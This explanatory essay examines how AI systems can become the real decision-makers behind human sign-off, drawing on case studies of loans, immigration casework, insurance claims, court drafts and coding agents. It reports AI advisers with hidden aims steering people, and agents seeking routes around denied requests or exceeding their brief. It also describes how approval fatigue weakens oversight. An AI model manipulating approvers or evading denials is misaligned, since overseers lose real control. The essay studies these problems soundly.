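# Formal approval and actual decisions: accountability under AI oversight rules

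## What is the difference between approving a decision and making it?

Human oversight is a common safeguard in rules on artificial intelligence (AI). A system may analyse and advise, but a person supervises it and makes the final decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that governance frameworks now require this for high-risk systems, but that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. An AI system may select the evidence, frame the options and write the recommendation before the person sees anything. The person who signs has then approved a decision that the system largely made, although law and company procedure still treat it as the person's own.

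An invented bank makes consumer loans in the United States and the European Union. When someone applies, a statistical scoring model uses past repayment records to estimate how likely the applicant is to default. A language model then turns the score and the applicant's file (payslips, bank statements, a credit report) into a credit memo of about a page that recommends lending or declining. A credit officer reads the memo and signs. Under the bank's rules, the decision is hers, and she may open the file, ask the applicant for more papers, and sign against the recommendation. One applicant is a self-employed man who had two poor years and then a good one. The language model summed this up as "irregular income" and recommended declining, though it could have described the same three years as a recovery.

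The officer is the approver, the person whose sign-off makes the decision official. The actual decision-maker is the person or system whose input settles the outcome, so that a different input would have produced a different decision. If the officer would have lent the money after reading "recovering income", the language model settled this loan. If she went through the bank statements and would have declined under either wording, she settled it herself. Her signature looks the same in both cases. Tony Bader, a company executive, makes this point in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), also using a credit officer as an example. He says a final signature shows who was accountable but does not show who shaped the decision.

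Several sets of rules are relevant to such a bank. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to understand, monitor, override and stop a high-risk AI system, meaning one in a category the Act lists. Article 27 requires certain deployers, the organisations that use a system under their own authority, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first using a high-risk system. In the United States, supervisors' guidance on model risk sets out how banks should control the risk of loss or harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused models.

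### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) describe the same split inside firms. They call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In one of their examples, shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors that they barely control. Top executives may dominate the board, and those executives in turn often rubber-stamp what the company's divisions propose.

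In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose at most one project from several that look alike at first. Some projects would do real damage, so a superior who knows nothing does better to choose none than to pick at random. Each party can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The superior's effort succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate's with probability *e*; whoever fails learns nothing. The subordinate then proposes his favourite, which need not be hers, since it may bring him perks, a better career or less work. If her first choice would earn her a profit of *B*, his earns her α*B* on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their aims agree.

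An informed superior picks the project she prefers, whatever her subordinate proposed, and so has real as well as formal authority. An uninformed superior accepts an informed subordinate's proposal because it is worth α*B* to her on average, while doing nothing is worth zero and guessing is worth less than zero. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. As an invented example, suppose the credit officer is informed about one file in five and the system makes an informed recommendation on 95 files in 100. The system then has real authority over 76 per cent of the loans (0.8 × 0.95), even though the officer signs all of them.

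In the model, the superior decides how hard to try to inform herself by weighing the burden of a little more effort against the gain from being informed, which is (1 − α*e*)*B*. That gain shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed and as his aims come closer to hers. With α and *e* both at 0.6, it is 64 per cent of *B*; with both at 0.95, it is about 10 per cent. A bank that installs a better scoring model therefore gives its officer less reason to open the file, even if no one becomes careless.

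Overload also shifts real authority to subordinates. When a superior has many subordinates, attending to each one makes it harder to attend to the others. She learns less about every proposal and endorses some that she would have rejected had she known more. A longer queue of files has the same effect on the credit officer. Urgency also shifts authority to subordinates. Aghion and Tirole model a case where the superior starts investigating only once the proposal has arrived, and every day of investigation delays the profit. The shorter the project's useful life, the less she investigates, and if α is high enough she approves without investigating.

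They also distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify at no cost, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. A credit memo contains both. The officer can quickly check a stated salary against a payslip, but "irregular" is a judgement, and she can test it only by reading the statements herself. In the model, the subordinate also chooses which findings to pass on, so a superior can confirm everything she is given and still not know what he left out.

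### Where the comparison with an AI system fails

The management scholar Nicolai Foss applied Aghion and Tirole's model to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, in a November 2026 essay called "The Illusion of 'a Human in the Loop'?". As Heil (2026) summarises the argument in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, when a manager signs off on an investment, the real choice may lie with whoever collected and analysed the figures, and an AI agent can now fill that role. Foss cautions that AI agents are not subordinates with incentives in the usual sense. This matters because the subordinate's incentives have two separate functions in the model.

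The subordinate's self-interest helps explain why his proposals stray from what the superior would want. A language model that drafts credit memos has no career to advance and no dislike of hard work, but it can still lean one way because of its training data or the instructions that the bank or a vendor wrote for it. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), set an AI agent's leanings by coin flip, and the analysts working with it followed them 86 per cent of the time. So α can fall below 1 without self-interest. A superior can often guess at a colleague's bias by asking what he stands to gain, but that doesn't work with a language model. To notice its bias, the officer would have to compare its recommendations across hundreds of files, and she sees them one at a time.

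The other job concerns effort. A human subordinate looks harder for good projects when he expects his proposals to stand, so a superior who gives up some control gets more initiative in return. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best with some overload, taking on more subordinates than would be profitable if their effort stayed the same, because an overloaded superior can credibly promise not to interfere. The bank gets no such gain in effort, because its scoring model computes the same score whether or not the officer reads the file. Overloading her saves wages and speeds up lending, which may be reason enough, but it doesn't improve the model's advice.

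Another difference is that the superior in the model knows α and *e*, and rubber-stamping is her best policy given those values. A credit officer may never have seen an error rate for the system she relies on. If so, she can't tell whether accepting its recommendations is her best policy, although it could be.

### Accountability and its gaps

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The word is often used more loosely, to mean little more than good conduct. In Bovens's sense, the actor must explain and justify what he or she did, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. A superior, for example, can call in a subordinate who gave bad advice, ask him to explain it, and dismiss him. The forum need not impose consequences, but Bovens argues that unless they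 are possible, the actor is only providing information. Transparency is also not enough, because publishing facts does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise them.

Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but his definition fits a bank well enough. An actor can be a person or an organisation, and a forum can be a superior, a court or an audit office. The credit officer answers to the head of lending, and the bank answers to its supervisor and the courts. The language model is not an actor in this sense because, although it can generate a justification on request, it has no obligation to give one and an adverse judgement has no consequences for it.

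Together with the distinction between formal and real authority, this shows how accountability can fail. The party with formal authority is held accountable because the signature identifies whom a forum should question, but the party with the information controls the decision. An accountability gap arises when the party that must answer for a decision did not control it, or when the party that controlled it does not have to answer.

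Suppose an auditor asks the officer why she turned down the self-employed applicant. If she had no time to look beyond the memo, she can only repeat it, and reprimanding her will not change the next memo. She is answerable for a decision she did not control. Now suppose the memo's recommendation came from one line in the language model's instructions, written by a product team, that treats any fall in income as a warning sign. That team decided this loan and perhaps thousands of others, and if no forum can question its members, the people in control are not answerable. Either problem can occur without the other. If the team answers to the bank's supervisor for its instruction, the officer may still be blamed for a refusal she could not have influenced. If the bank questions nobody else and excuses the officer because she followed procedure, no one answers for the refusal.

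There is still a serious argument for holding the signer accountable. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior checks more when she has more at stake, so the prospect of a reprimand gives an officer more reason to read the file. But checking also takes effort in the model, and an officer with a full queue may find that no plausible penalty makes it worthwhile to read every file closely. She then risks a reprimand without gaining control over the decisions. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) cites research in which human oversight policies often failed both to prevent harm and to stabilise accountability as regulators expect.

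### Influence, deference and delegation

The officer need not resist the system. A recommendation can affect her decision in several ways, some of which leave her more control than others.

Influence is the weakest. The officer notices a missed payment because of the memo, weighs it along with everything else, and reaches a view. Any competent adviser has influence, and a system without it would be a waste of money. Deference goes further. The officer adopts the recommendation because of where it comes from, instead of working the question out herself. She can do so knowingly. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who is informed enough to overrule but lets minor matters go to keep a reputation for restraint. They distinguish her from the superior who rubber-stamps because she knows too little to do anything else.

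Deferring to good advice is often the right policy. Suppose the system misjudges 10 applicants in 100 and the officer, working alone, misjudges 20. If she accepts every recommendation, the bank makes 10 mistakes. Overriding reduces that number only if the system is wrong in more than half of the files she overrides, assuming all mistakes are equally bad. If she picked files to override at random, nine out of ten overrides would turn a correct recommendation into a mistake. A low override rate, the share of cases in which the approver departs from the recommendation, is therefore weak evidence by itself of how carefully she reviews files, because a careful officer with an excellent system and an inattentive officer with a poor one will both have low rates.

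Thomas A. Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, accepts that deferring to reliably better advice is often rational, but he argues that the effects accumulate. According to his abstract, posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), many sound decisions to defer may wear away the capacities on which human control depends. This happens over a career, and in institutions that ask for reasons only from people who depart from a recommendation. Smith's claim is an argument rather than a measured result, but it explains how a practice can be harmless in each file and still harm the bank over ten years.

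Delegation is a standing arrangement, whereas deference is a choice about a single case. The bank's board could delegate openly by resolving that the system decides all loans below a certain amount and naming a manager to answer for the results. Aghion and Tirole reserve the word "delegation" for transfers of this kind, in which formal authority moves and the superior can no longer overrule. Delegation is implicit when a decision passes to an AI system through working practice and nobody has authorised the transfer. The officer keeps her formal authority, and the transfer does not appear on paper.

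In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) warns of much the same problem, which he calls de facto delegation and which a human in the loop can mask. He draws on a September 2026 report in which the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asks that a reviewer be informed and independent enough to form her own view. Crick adds that she needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Under implicit delegation, an officer has lost some of these conditions, usually the time or the information, whereas an officer who merely defers still has them all and could use them on the next file.

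The bank did authorise a language model to write memos. Passi and Singh (2026) observe in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a user who gives an AI agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal. The same holds even for summarising a file, where someone or something has to choose which facts to include. If the board had openly delegated the decision, a forum could ask its members why they trusted the system with it, and they would have to answer for that choice. When the delegation is implicit, there is no record of such a choice, and the only name on the loan is the officer's.

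## How does a decision pass to an AI system without anyone delegating it?

Implicit delegation usually starts with a sensible step, such as an office buying software to sort a backlog or a clerk asking a chatbot for a first draft. The same person continues to sign the decisions. Regulators' files, court papers and company data document several working practices that can shift a decision to software in this way. Two of the best-documented cases, at the UK Home Office and the American health insurer Cigna, involve fairly simple software. The Home Office says its tool is not trained on data, and Cigna says its tool does not use AI to review claims. Both cases are still relevant because an official can rubber-stamp the output of a fixed rule as easily as that of a language model.

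### Selection and ranking

A caseworker can decide only the cases that reach her. The Home Office, which runs immigration control in the UK, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which cases its staff should take up next. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator on a freedom of information dispute, quotes the Home Office's description of the tool. Each "business rule" includes or excludes records with certain features and recommends an immigration action to consider. IPIC lists the results in order of priority, and managers can narrow them. A member of staff then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

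The Home Office stressed that IPIC only recommends which case to move forward, not whether to grant an application or release someone on bail. That limits its influence, but the order of a list still matters when staff cannot reach the end of it. If a list holds 5,000 cases and a team has time for 400, the ranking determines what happens to the other 4,600 for now, without anyone accepting or rejecting anything. The Home Office relied on this effect to justify withholding parts of the user guides, on the grounds that people who knew the criteria could make sure their cases ranked low and so escape enforcement.

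An auditor who opened one of the 400 files would see that an official had considered a recommendation and accepted it. The auditor would need the rule that selected the case, and all the records it ran on, to find which cases it had excluded or why this case came before the others. The Home Office says it checks a random sample from its data and business rules every year. This check could expose a faulty rule if the sample includes cases the rule left out.

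### Unequal effort

Smith worries about institutions that ask for reasons only from people who depart from a recommendation. Reports about IPIC describe a similar rule, under which an official who rejects a recommendation must explain why, while one who accepts it need not. Suppose an official doubts 10 recommendations out of 50 and needs four minutes to write each explanation. If she acts on her doubts, she spends 40 minutes writing explanations, while a less doubtful colleague can spend that time on other work. No manager has told her to agree with the tool, but she finishes faster if she does.

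The Home Office disputes that its staff are under such pressure. It told the ICO that it encourages them to reject recommendations they think inappropriate and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a recommendation also takes some work, since an official must still enter the action in the main casework system before anything happens. Asking officials to explain rejections is also useful, because the people who maintain the rules can learn where the rules go wrong.

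The ICO accepted the Home Office's account and found that the user guides supported it. But the ICO was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold documents, and it did not test how carefully officials review cases. The campaign group Privacy International raised that question with the ICO in August 2025, in a data protection complaint about IPIC and a second tool, used in reviews of electronic monitoring. The complaint cites solicitors who had seen case files in which officials accepted recommendations without giving reasons.

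If officials explain only why they reject the tool's recommendations, the files will have the least detail on the cases where the tool may have made the decision. When an official accepts a recommendation, an auditor would see only that she accepted it, and perhaps when. The auditor couldn't tell whether she had read the case first.

### Summaries

People read summaries to avoid reading the original, so they are unlikely to discover what a summary leaves out. Local authorities in England use language models to summarise social care case notes. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025), a researcher at the London School of Economics, tested whether language models treat men and women alike. He took the care records of 617 older people from one London authority, made a copy of each with the gender swapped, and had four models summarise both versions: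 Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and two models from 2019 for comparison. Since the paired records differed only in gender, a consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

Gemma showed the largest differences. Terms for serious health problems appeared significantly more often in its summaries about men, according to Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* (2025). Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* describes two summaries of the same notes. One said an 84-year-old man had a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility", while the other described a woman as "independent" despite her limitations. Llama 3 showed no such bias. A council's choice of supplier could therefore affect how ill its female clients appear to be, and the social worker who reads the summary probably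 had no say in that choice.

A social worker who believes that a woman is coping may offer her less help. Rickman compared summaries, not the care people later received. His study therefore shows that the model can change what the approver reads, but not how often this changes the decision, which would depend on how many social workers go back to the notes.

The Home Office also uses language models in asylum cases. One tool summarises interviews with applicants, and another searches information about their countries of origin and writes up the results. Three barristers examined both tools for the Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, and EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports their conclusions. In a pilot, 9 per cent of the interview summaries were inaccurate. The barristers found no safeguard requiring caseworkers to check a summary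 against the interview. They also understood that applicants neither see the summary nor learn that AI produced it, although they are the most likely to notice mistakes.

A file that contains both the notes and the summary lets an auditor compare them, but doesn't show which one the official read. Even a careful comparison could miss the kind of bias Rickman found. A woman can have poor mobility and still be independent, so each summary may seem accurate on its own. The slant is visible only when the two summaries are compared, and a real case file contains only one of them.

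### Drafts

Anyone who edits a draft starts from another writer's choice of facts and arguments. In the summer of 2025 two US federal courts issued error-ridden orders that staff had prepared with AI. The judges explained what had happened in letters to the courts' administrative office that October, after Senator Charles Grassley asked whether they had used AI.

One order came from Mississippi, where Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools on 20 July (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use*). Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant", and that the court had then posted an early draft without the usual reviews. The other was an opinion of 30 June by Judge Neals of New Jersey in a securities case about the company CorMedix.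 Neals (2025) wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research and that an early draft was released by mistake. Between them, the orders misquoted state law, named people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

Neither letter shows that an AI tool decided a case. Wingate maintains that the mistakes did not affect the core legal reasoning or the outcome, and if he is right, he remained the actual decision-maker. Still, both judges say their chambers put every draft through several levels of review, yet each court issued a text under a judge's name without that review. The parties could not tell from the name whether the judge had checked the text.

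The official records contain little explanation of the errors. The Mississippi docket shows that the court replaced the order after three days. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that a later order called the errors "clerical", and that Wingate held that his prompt correction was enough and he owed no further explanation. In the CorMedix case, a footnote in the final opinion says that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but doesn't mention AI. Both judges removed the originals from public view so that nobody would cite them, although a later motion in the Mississippi case includes a copy.

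Opposing lawyers found the errors because they had a strong incentive to check each quotation. If the drafts had been accurate but one-sided in their choice of facts, those lawyers would have had much less to point to. Most people who receive an official decision have no lawyer to read it.

### Chatbots that nobody approved

The CorMedix case also shows how AI can enter a decision without the approver's knowledge. Neals's chambers and the intern's law school both prohibited generative AI for legal research and drafting, but the intern used ChatGPT anyway and told no one.

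Neals had announced his rule only by word of mouth but has since put it in writing. A written rule makes it easier to discipline another intern who breaks it, but it doesn't help a judge recognise a chatbot's work in a memo. He also mentions in his letter that ordinary research tools now have built-in AI that users can't avoid, which complicates any such rule. The vendor of his own citation checker has added AI to it. An employee who has used only approved software may still have relied on a language model.

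One intern's conduct doesn't show how common the practice is. The known cases are also likely to be unrepresentative, because readers can detect AI use from a made-up quotation but not from a plausible paragraph.

This use of a chatbot is the hardest practice for an auditor to detect. The file would contain a research note or draft under an employee's name, with no sign that a chatbot had contributed. If the organisation keeps a list of its AI systems, the chatbot will not be on it. Measuring how often staff follow the official system's recommendations could also miss the chatbot advice that settled the case.

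### Volume

Cigna is an extreme case of the overload that Aghion and Tirole describe. The company uses a program called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". According to a lawsuit reported by Healthcare Dive, PxDx flags claims in which the test or procedure is not one that Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors then sign off on the denials in batches. If the reported figures are right, those doctors had almost no chance to learn anything about the claims they denied.

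The news organisation ProPublica reported on the system on 25 March 2023. Patients who sued Cigna repeat ProPublica's main figures in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), which says that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of medical review in total. Because 1.2 seconds is only an average, most claims may have had no individual attention if doctors approved denials in batches.

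Cigna rejects this account. In court it called ProPublica's report "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstand how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. It has also described the process as an industry-standard review, similar to one that the federal agency running Medicare has used for many years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. That plaintiff had brought a similar case in Connecticut, and the California case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, continued. On 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let the proposed class action go ahead in part, but found that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing on some counts and required changes to the complaint, according to Bloomberg Government's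 *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. The ruling did not decide whether the doctors had reviewed anything.

Cigna's defence has some force, because checking a procedure against a list may need no medical judgement, and a doctor who spent ten minutes on it might reach the same answer. But in that case whoever wrote the list made the decision, and the doctor's signature adds nothing to it. The plaintiffs object that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would determine whether care was medically necessary, but that the directors took no part in reviewing claims.

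A single patient's file would show a denial and the doctor responsible for it, as the policy requires. The pace becomes apparent only when someone compares the approval times of thousands of files. Patients cannot make that comparison, and ProPublica relied on internal documents and former employees for its reporting.

### AI agents that keep asking

An AI agent can overload a single user in the same way. Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file, and a long task can involve hundreds of requests. Users then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which an operator gets less practice as an automated system does more, and so becomes less able to step in when the system fails. They add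 that developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version. An agent could then learn to write plans that are easy to skim, which tired reviewers would be more likely to approve.

Their paper argues from earlier research and reports no new measurements. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

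Anthropic published these results to support a product that replaces most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, and people with less at stake check less. Both points are reasons to doubt that the 13.6 per cent figure would hold in a real company. The decline over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

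The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. A plan describes the agent's intentions in ordinary language, whereas a permission request often consists of a command whose effects the user has to work out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script, where approval authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative requests played a part in 31 of the reports. In 80, the user had turned on a setting that approves everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of interruptions. Reports of accidents can't show how often such settings cause harm, but they do show how some users deal with frequent requests.

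Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly described growing less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests, which the study interprets as possible habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. They also found that agents could do more than asked while staying within their permissions. They found too that an agent will look for another way to proceed if a user denies its request, so a refusal may not settle the matter as fully as the user thinks.

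A user who frequently approves an agent's actions may still be in control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's data on working agents, which suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong, which could be better oversight than reading every request.

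A log of an agent's work can look more thorough than any other record of human oversight because it can show an approval beside every step. An auditor could use the timestamps to identify users who answered a request within a second. For slower answers, the log would not show whether the user had understood the command. If a user had switched off approval requests, the log would contain few approvals or none.

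### The bank loan

All these practices could affect the self-employed man's application, though the bank intended none of them. Suppose his file contains three years of bank statements. The language model quotes figures from the two poor years, leaves out a long contract he signed in the third, and calls his income irregular. The credit officer has 80 files in an eight-hour day, or six minutes for each. The bank requires a written justification only if she departs from the recommendation. Reading the statements would take her 20 minutes and writing the justification another ten, so lending to this man would take the time allotted to five files.

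She hesitates and pastes the memo into a chatbot on her own phone to ask whether declining seems reasonable. The chatbot has only the memo to work from, and it agrees. She now believes she has a second opinion. She declines the loan and also signs the letter to the applicant, which the bank's software drafted and which gives irregular income as the reason.

An auditor would find the application, the statements, the memo, her decision and a letter that matches it. The decision and the letter agree because both came from the memo, though the auditor might take their consistency as a sign of care. The file would not show her question to the chatbot, the six minutes she had, or that she never got to the contract.

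Later the bank adds an AI agent that collects missing documents and asks the officer to approve each step. Most requests are trivial, such as sending a reminder or correcting an address. One is to close an application as incomplete because the applicant has not replied in ten days. She approves it along with the reminders. The applicant loses the loan without the officer seeing a credit memo, and the log shows her approval.

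Improving only one of these practices might not change who makes the decision. If the bank halved the officer's queue, she would have 12 minutes per file, still too little to read the statements. If it stopped asking for justifications, she could override the memo more easily but would have no more reason to suspect it was wrong. To find out who decided the self-employed man's loan application, the bank would have to give officers the same file with a different memo, or with none, and see whether they still declined it.

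## How far do people who sign off on AI output decide for themselves?

In a trial Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the kind of test the bank would need, with professional data analysts instead of credit officers. They randomly varied an AI agent's advice and measured how often the analysts' choices varied with it.

### The coin-flip trial

The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of an intervention. Each worked with Claude Code for about an hour on data from an invented farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an optional advisory service for its members, and each participant had to recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. Its board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

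*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four choices of method that an analyst had to make before making that recommendation. She could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. She could compare the farms' production after adjusting for other differences between them, or compare how their production had changed over time. Her estimate could cover all the member farms or only those that had enrolled, and it could count every farm equally or give more weight to the bigger producers. A competent analyst could defend either option in each pair.

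For each analyst and each question, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026). The analysts, who did not know about the coin flips, chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time.

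If the agent had no influence, the analysts would have agreed with it about half the time, because a coin flip determined which option it favoured, regardless of their preferences. Suppose the agent favours option A for half the analysts and option B for the other half, and 86 per cent of each group follow it. Then 86 per cent of the first group choose A, but only 14 per cent of the second group do. The difference is 72 percentage points (2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72), which is the effect the trial reports.

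This figure also gives an estimate of who decided. The analysts would have made some choices the same way whatever the agent favoured, and the agent's option matches half of those by chance. If the agent's lean settled a share *s* of the choices, the rate of agreement is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, which is 0.86 when *s* is 0.72. The agent therefore actually decided about 72 per cent of these choices, and the analysts about 28 per cent. This assumes that no analyst picked an option because the agent opposed it. If some did, even more of the choices depended on which option the agent favoured.

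The agent also had a randomly chosen lean on the final recommendation, but its effect there was much smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time). Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support. That effect, at 23 points, was not significant either (p = 0.110). Each analyst made four choices of method but only one recommendation, so these tests had less data.

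The agent's leans on the four earlier questions predicted 82 per cent of the analysts' recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. This suggests that the analysts did not take back control at the end. The analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but the result has a simple explanation. The choice of method moves the estimate above or below the board's threshold, and the recommendation mostly follows from the estimate. A credit officer could be in the same position if she faithfully applied the bank's lending rules to an income figure when the language model had chosen how to calculate it.

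### How the agent prevailed, and how far the result extends

According to KIberblick, the agent argued for one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. In 77 per cent of the decisions it stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39 per cent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent did not need to deceive the analysts, many of whom probably had no view for it to change.

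When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched sides 60 per cent of the time. That was 53 percentage points more than when the agent agreed with them, so few were changing their minds for other reasons. 凤凰网 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference.

The trial has several limits. The researchers told the agent to take sides, and an agent without such instructions might argue less forcefully, though it would still have preferences. In a separate check, an agent that was not told to take sides chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and almost a third had no more than two years' experience of analysis. They may also have been less careful because no real farm depended on the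 answer.

The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. Late registration weakens that protection, but a flexible choice of analysis seems unlikely to have produced a 72-point effect by itself, and the researchers published non-significant results for two of the registered tests.

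The agent also seems to have improved the work. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI and 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The coin flips determined what the agent favoured, not who had one, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, the gap in serious flaws is large, and a manager who saw only these figures would have good reason to give every analyst an agent.

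Both findings can be true, because avoiding a coding error and choosing what to measure are different tasks. A reviewer who looks for errors will find fewer of them and may not notice that the agent chose what to measure. The risk grows if many teams use the same model. If analysts at ten banks all accepted the same default, their results would appear to confirm one another, although they would all depend on one model's choice.

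### What people report about their own decisions

Approvers' own accounts of their decisions can understate an AI agent's influence. In the coin-flip trial, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. None suspected that somebody had set the agent's preferences. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

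Not all of this is self-deception, since a person who accepts a good argument can fairly give it as her reason without saying where she heard it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. But an auditor reading the justifications would have had little chance of telling which choices came from the agent. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

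An experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found something similar with deliberately bad advice. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues had 233 people rate their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each person then consulted an AI adviser and rated the options again. One adviser was neutral, and two had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. One of these also used established persuasion techniques.

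The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds that people preferred an inferior option by roughly five to eight. In the financial decisions, preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points. Yet 86.8 per cent of participants called the first misaligned adviser helpful in those decisions, and 78.9 per cent the second, against 97.5 per cent for the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, participants rated the first misaligned adviser helpful almost as often as the neutral one, at 86.5 against 87.2 per cent. A bank that surveyed its officers about a biased memo-writing model might get similarly high ratings.

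People misjudged outside influence on their decisions long before language models existed. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices affected both groups' valuations equally, although the agents had seven to nine years' experience on average. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but most of the agents denied it and cited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

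### When the advice is wrong

Neither option in the coin-flip trial was wrong, so the trial could not measure automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output even when there are signs that it is wrong. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Researchers usually test for it by planting errors and counting how many people accept them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors were free to ignore the AI, and all had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate its answers. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes one of the trial's six written cases. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that grew worse over the day,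 and her blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, which disrupts signals between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited a muscle test that was not in the case notes the doctors had.

Half the doctors could consult accurate advice on all six cases, while the other half could consult advice that contained errors in three. The first group averaged 84.9 per cent on a score for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent. If the three faulty cases account for the whole gap of 11.6 points, and each case counted equally, the second group's scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. Everyone took the course, so the trial cannot measure how much it helped, but doctors who had taken it still scored lower when some of the advice was wrong.

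Bihorac also describes a 2023 study in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased model, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. The researchers then showed them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. This could in principle have exposed the bias, but it recovered little of the lost accuracy.

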